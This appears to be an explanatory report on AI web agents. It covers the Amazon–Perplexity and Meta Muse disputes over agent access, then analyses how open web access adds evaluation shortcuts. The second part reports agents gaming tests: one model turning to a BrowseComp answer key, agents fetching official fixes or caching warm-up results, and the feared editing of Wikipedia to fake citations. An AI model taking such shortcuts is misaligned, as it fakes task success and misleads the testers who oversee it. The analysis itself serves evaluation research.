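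Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the decision was the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The ruling was narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, and, in a footnote, that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court decided who had accessed the store, but left open whether a store may refuse customers' agents. After the ruling, a Perplexity spokesperson spoke of the right of internet users "to choose whatever AI they want", which goes well beyond what the court held.

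Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

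Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut some claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, which doesn't mean that Amazon has proved them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

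The user asked for a purchase and Perplexity decided that the agent would not identify itself, so the disputed approach did not come from the model, as with the paywalled article.

### Amazon blocks Meta's Muse

Amazon has also turned away Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta declined. In September 2026, customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

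According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, because they stay in secure storage. Both statements can be true, since Meta's system could store login details without showing them to the agent.

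The wording of the notice suggests that the legal argument may turn to Amazon's contract with its customers. Under the appeals court's reasoning, Amazon has little basis for a CFAA claim against Perplexity, but the court expressly did not rule on that contract. The court's reasoning may also not apply to Muse. The court relied on customers reaching Amazon through their own computers, whereas Muse runs on a private virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Mint. No court has ruled on whether that difference matters.

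### Does an agent inherit its user's access?

Perplexity defends user agents by comparing its product to a human assistant who looks something up for an employer. It argues that a rule against automated tools acting for users would also cover e-mail programs and web browsers. It warns of a two-tier internet in which people's access depends on whether the companies that run the web's infrastructure approve of their tools. That would matter to someone who relies on an agent to compare prices or read about a medical condition.

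Several public-interest groups opposed Amazon in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-crime laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Someone can reject that reading and still think a shop should be able to refuse agents by means other than a criminal statute.

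Site owners reply that they can accept a customer without accepting every tool the customer uses. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. It also argues that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show customers products that don't reflect their history. The second argument is weaker, because a customer who sends an agent has presumably decided to do without those pages.

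Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in his comments on McCarthy's article that site operators need to be able to turn away hostile traffic, but will claim more power than they need if the law lets them. He adds that if sites can set limits by contract, people may face serious legal risk for everyday browsing because they didn't check whether each site allowed their tools. He also asks what a ruling that clears Perplexity means for its users, since by the court's reasoning they are the ones who accessed Amazon.

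Comparing an agent to a human assistant works better for some barriers than for others. An agent that reads an article its user has paid for is consistent with the paywall's purpose, and one that logs in with its user's credentials at least identifies the right account. The comparison fails for CAPTCHAs because they test whether the visitor is human, so an agent can't truthfully pass one, even on a person's behalf. Bot blocks are similar because they exclude automated traffic regardless of which customer it serves.

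Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether agents identify themselves. A site that tries to block unidentified agents might also block people, so it has little power to refuse them. But once agents identify themselves, a dominant shop can exclude every agent except its own. Cloudflare wants agents to identify themselves, and notes that ChatGPT agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets a site verify which agent is visiting.

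Some companies have tried paying publishers instead. Perplexity's Comet Plus subscription gives its agent access to premium news from publishers including Gannett and Der Spiegel, and passes 80% of subscribers' fees on to them, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity says its Comet Plus browser will save online journalism*. The publishers also earn money when an agent uses their articles to complete a task. TechRadar's reviewer doubts that the arrangement serves either publishers or readers well. It gives the agent a lawful way through a paywall, but only for publishers that have signed up, and it doesn't help a shop like Amazon that doesn't want the agent there even for payment.

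## Why does open web access create more shortcuts?

Open web access gives an agent new ways to reach a passing result and removes none, so it can only add shortcuts. It also adds legitimate ways to do the task, so an agent with web access doesn't necessarily take shortcuts more often. How often it does depends on whether a shortcut is easier to find or requires less effort than the intended work.

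### Available, accepted and intended routes

Let A be the set of routes an agent can take, G the routes the grader accepts, and I the routes the user or tester intended. The shortcuts are the routes that are in both A and G but not in I:

S = (A ∩ G) \ I

Web access enlarges A to a set A′ that contains everything in A. If G and I stay the same, then

(A ∩ G) \ I ⊆ (A′ ∩ G) \ I

so every earlier shortcut still exists. On the mock airline site, an agent without web access can already book a student fare for someone who isn't a student. With web access, it can still do that, and it can also find the published file with the expected flight number.

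The set of honest routes, A ∩ G ∩ I, can't shrink either, for the same reason. An agent with web access might read an independent guide to the airline's fare rules and find the right ticket sooner.

The conclusion can fail if G or I changes along with web access. A tester who turns on web access may also start reading trajectories and rejecting copied answers, which makes G smaller. Or the tester may decide that any public page is a fair source, which turns some shortcuts into intended routes.

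The argument also counts routes without saying how often agents take them. Suppose that at each step an agent has probability h of completing an honest route and probability s of completing a shortcut, and that it continues until it completes one of them. The chance that it finishes by a shortcut is

s / (s + h)

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Situation | h | s | Runs that end in a shortcut |
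|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Web access, ordinary question | 4% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Web access, very hard question | 0.05% | 0.2% | 80% |

On the ordinary question, web access doubles the chance of a shortcut at each step but quadruples the chance of honest success, so fewer runs end in a shortcut. The very hard question resembles those in the BrowseComp runs where Claude Opus 4.6 turned to the answer key after hundreds of honest searches failed. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a real agent may notice a shortcut and decline it.

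Shao and colleagues similarly argue that as tests have moved from fixed question sets to simulators, sandboxes and live environments, each gain in realism has added ways to score well without using the intended skill. They conclude that every available action that can raise the score is effectively part of the task.

### What the web adds

The most obvious shortcut that open web access adds is looking up published answers. CAISI points to sites that host the test itself and to records of how people solved the real problems that testers built the tasks from. Anyone can post an answer on the web, whereas a closed environment contains only the answers its builders left in it by mistake.

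When testers publish agents' logs, later agents can find answers there too, as in the case that Pang and colleagues describe.

On the open web, agents also face rules that no task author can list. Someone who builds a mock shop knows its rules because they wrote them. Even in the controlled setting of ST-WebAgentBench, Levy and colleagues needed about eight policies per task. An agent on the open web may visit dozens of sites, each with its own terms and customs. Some limits, such as not cancelling a stranger's gym booking, are so obvious that nobody writes them down. A grader that checks only the result will pass an agent that broke these rules to get it.

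Pages can also change after a tester has checked the task. Suppose the expected answer is that an airline allows two free bags, and the airline later cuts the allowance to one. An agent that reads the current page answers "one" and fails, while an agent that copies the old answer from a leaked dataset passes. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents on older versions of websites, warns that changing data makes the expected outcome of a live task unreliable.

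Yuan and colleagues cite two estimates of how quickly tasks go out of date in Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks from 137 websites. In one, 12% of a sample had expired within a year, and in the other, nearly half of the original tasks were outdated within two years. At a steady 12% a year, only about 23% would be outdated after two years (1 − 0.88²), so the estimates probably used different samples or standards, or the losses sped up.

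Finally, actions on live sites have lasting effects on other people. A tester can reset a mock site after each run, but not a real one. An agent may also be able to change a public page so that its answer looks correct. Researchers discussed this possibility as early as 2021.

### What WebGPT's developers expected in 2021

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references. Human raters compared its answers, partly on whether the references supported them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so answers were already online.

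To prevent copying, the researchers removed all search results from Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. Text matching can catch copies on sites that a blocklist misses, but not reworded copies.

Nakano and colleagues also noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own claim. No human demonstrator had done this, but if the model happened to try it, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. In the notation above, the edit would be outside I but in G, because a rater would see a claim with a supporting page. It wasn't in A, because the browser couldn't submit forms, so Nakano and colleagues judged the risk to be very low.

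They argued that as models become more capable, developers should have to provide stronger evidence of safety before giving them web access, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, traps meant to catch exploitative behaviour early.

When OpenAI announced the system, it acknowledged that even following links can have side effects, but considered the model far from capable of exploiting them dangerously. A commenter on *WebGPT*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, explained that following a link sends a GET request, which by web standards should only fetch a page but does more on many sites. Browsers that loaded links in advance had logged users out, deleted files and even banned people. The agent could therefore do more than its short list of commands suggested.

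Later agents could do much more than follow links. In the live tests for *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), the researchers noticed that their agent could generate harmful actions, so they checked every action by hand before it ran. Manual checking is practical for a small experiment but not for a product. Today's computer-use agents routinely fill in forms, so the main reason for the low estimate in 2021 no longer applies to them.

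### How exposure grows with the length of a run

An agent that reads more pages has more chances to come across a leaked answer. If each page has probability p of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one in n pages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every page is clean. If p is 0.0005, or one page in 2,000, the chance of exposure is 4.9% in a run of 100 pages and about 39% in a run of 1,000. A negligible risk in a short search can therefore become substantial in a long one. If other people's copies and logs doubled p to 0.001, the chance for the 100-page run would rise to 9.5%.

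Real pages aren't independent, because some questions have leaked to many sites and others to none. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.001 and the other half have no leaks. The average p is still 0.0005, but average exposure over 1,000 pages falls from about 39% to about 32%, because many leaks occur in runs that have already found one. Returning to the same page also adds no new chance of finding a leak.

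Targeted searching makes exposure more likely, because an agent that searches for the question's exact wording or the test's name is no longer sampling ordinary pages. If each search result has a 5% chance of containing the answer, 20 results give a 64% chance of exposure, which is higher than the chance from 1,000 ordinary pages. The model therefore works best for accidental exposure and can badly underestimate exposure from deliberate searching.

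Figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check. They report how many of Tongyi Deep Research's turns, and how many of its questions, involved an explicit answer leak. The fourth column of the table applies the formula to the average run, with turns in place of pages:

| Test | Turns per question | Turns with a leak | Predicted share of questions | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 15.9 | 2.32% | 31.1% | 24.3% |
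| MMLU (medical subjects) | 6.2 | 1.65% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 9.9 | 0.34% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 6.6 | 0.47% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| HLE-149 | 14.2 | 0.24% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 10.2 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The formula predicts too many exposed questions on every test, partly because leaks cluster. On MedMCQA, 769 leaking turns affected only 507 questions. Differences in run length also lower the true figure, because extra turns add less exposure to a run that is already long. This comparison checks how much leaks cluster. It doesn't show that the formula could forecast exposure on a new test, since p comes from the same runs.

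Run length also explains little of the difference between these tests. Runs on MedMCQA and HLE-149 were about equally long, but the share of questions with a leak was 12 times as high on MedMCQA. The difference seems to depend more on how widely people have republished each test's answers.

### Evidence from turning search off

If web access mainly helped agents by giving them leaked answers, their scores should rise most on tests with many leaks. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research on all six tests with and without web search:

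| Test | Score without search | Score with search | Gain in points | Questions with an explicit leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| HLE-149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |

Leaked answers can raise a score by no more than the percentage of questions that have them. They therefore account for less than one point of the 12.2-point gain on MedXpertQA and at most two points of the 9.4-point gain on HLE-149. Cases the leak detector missed barely change these limits. On the other four tests, leaks are common enough to explain the whole gain in principle, though the agent would have answered many of the questions with leaks correctly anyway.

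The results for MedXpertQA and HLE-149 are good evidence that web access gives agents useful ways to reach an answer besides finding it leaked. Some of these may not have been intended, because an agent may also have found an answer from a single clue. Tongyi Deep Research is also built to search, so turning search off may handicap it more than it would an ordinary model.

### Evidence from fixed collections and live sites

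Another approach is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find supporting web pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue. To add misleading pages, the researchers had a model split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the Google results. The finished collection has 100,195 documents.

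Those Google searches could have brought a leaked answer into the collection, but a tester can search its 100,195 documents and delete the answer, which they can't do on the live web.

Comparing an agent's score on this collection with its score on live BrowseComp wouldn't isolate the effect of shortcuts. The collection covers only questions whose evidence the team could verify, and these may be easier. Scores also depend on the search tool. With the same questions and documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9% using BM25, a traditional keyword method, and 70.1% using a newer tool that compares meanings. That 14.2-point gap is nearly three times the largest drop that Pang and colleagues found after blocking leaks on the live web.

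A collection built around the test's own questions may also make honest searching unusually easy. *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, uses two alternatives. One pairs the BrowseComp-Plus questions with ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens assembled independently of the test. The other pairs 232 BrowseComp-derived questions with about six million Wikipedia articles from November 2023. That snapshot predates BrowseComp's 2025 release, so it can't contain leaked copies of the questions, though an agent may still be able to find an answer from one clue.

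For computer-use agents, the comparison is between copies of websites that researchers host themselves and real ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a test of tedious browsing tasks, adds 70 similar tasks on real sites:

| Model | Self-hosted sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models did worse on real sites, so any extra shortcuts there weren't enough to raise their scores. GPT-4o's result on real sites amounts to four tasks, too few to show that it did better there. We can't tell from these scores whether the agents took more or fewer shortcuts on real sites, because the tasks were different, many real sites blocked the agents, and changing content made results hard to verify.

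The grader and the choice of sites can matter as much as whether the sites are live. Yuan and colleagues note that the agent Browser Use had a reported score of about 90% on WebVoyager, which covers 15 live sites, but scored only 30% on a broader test of 136 sites with rigorous human grading.

The experiment by Pang and colleagues comes closer to testing the argument because it kept the questions and the live web but blocked some of the routes. Scores fell by up to about five points. The experiment covers only published answers, not broken site rules or harm to other people. None of these comparisons counts every kind of shortcut by the same agent on the same tasks in both settings. That would require a frozen copy of the sites and people to label the routes in both sets of trajectories.

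Audits of individual tests suggest that web access matters much more in some tests than in others. Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, where agents could often find the source paper. On an internal browsing test, they found misleading scores in only three of 300 runs (1.0%), and none of the three involved a published answer. That test's questions may never have been public, which would explain the difference. Some coding agents with web access fetched the official fix in most of their trials.

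### Closed environments leak too

Agents also find shortcuts without web access. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in its Cybench environment accidentally contained a solution, and that agents had found it. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. An agent stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed run measured only how quickly it could look them up.

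Blocking web access can't remove answers that a model remembers. One task in AutoLab, another test in Shao and colleagues' audit, asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task description pointed to a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution and received full marks, though its trajectory showed no sign that it had worked the solution out.

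These cases show that closing an environment isn't enough to prevent shortcuts. They are consistent with the A, G and I argument, which is only that web access adds shortcuts to those already there. The main practical difference is that testers have more control over a closed environment. CAISI can delete a configuration file from its own environment, but a tester can't delete every copy of an answer from other people's websites.

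### The web also corrects mistakes

Web access lets an agent check facts, and removing it can introduce errors. Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT, which they built from GPT-3, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT outperformed GPT-3, giving true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked what happens if someone smashes a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that the person might get cut.

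The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of browsing, because WebGPT also had extra training on human feedback. The grading also differed, since people judged WebGPT's answers and GPT-3's were scored automatically. WebGPT also sometimes relied on bad sources. One answer included the claim that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations could make such mistakes more convincing.

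The benefit of open web access is clearer for facts that change. A model can't reliably know an airline's current baggage allowance from training, so a user who asks about it is better off with an agent that can read the airline's page, even though that agent has more possible shortcuts.

### Does a restricted web measure a different skill?

*WebCoach* (2025), which gives web agents a memory of earlier sessions, argues for testing on live sites. Real users face changing content, logins and redesigned pages, which saved copies or simulated sites may leave out. Yuan and colleagues also find controlled sites unrealistically clean, so they add pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to the controlled sites they use.

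This objection is strong when the tester wants to predict how an agent will perform for users. It is weaker when the tester wants to compare two models' search skills, because changes to the web between runs can favour one of them. *TimeWarp* notes that CAPTCHAs and similar barriers already interfere with automated testing and are likely to become stricter. An agent may therefore fail a live task because the site blocked it, which reveals little about how well it searches.

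Writing about security testing, Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that outside sources can make an agent look capable when it is mostly retrieving answers instead of reasoning. But a search agent is supposed to retrieve information, so the tester has to specify which sources it may use and which would invalidate the test.

One proposal is to combine a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a live set that testers keep refreshing. This could work for web agents if the stable tasks used a fixed collection of web pages and the live ones used current sites. Testers would still have to read the trajectories from the live tasks to find out which routes the agents took.
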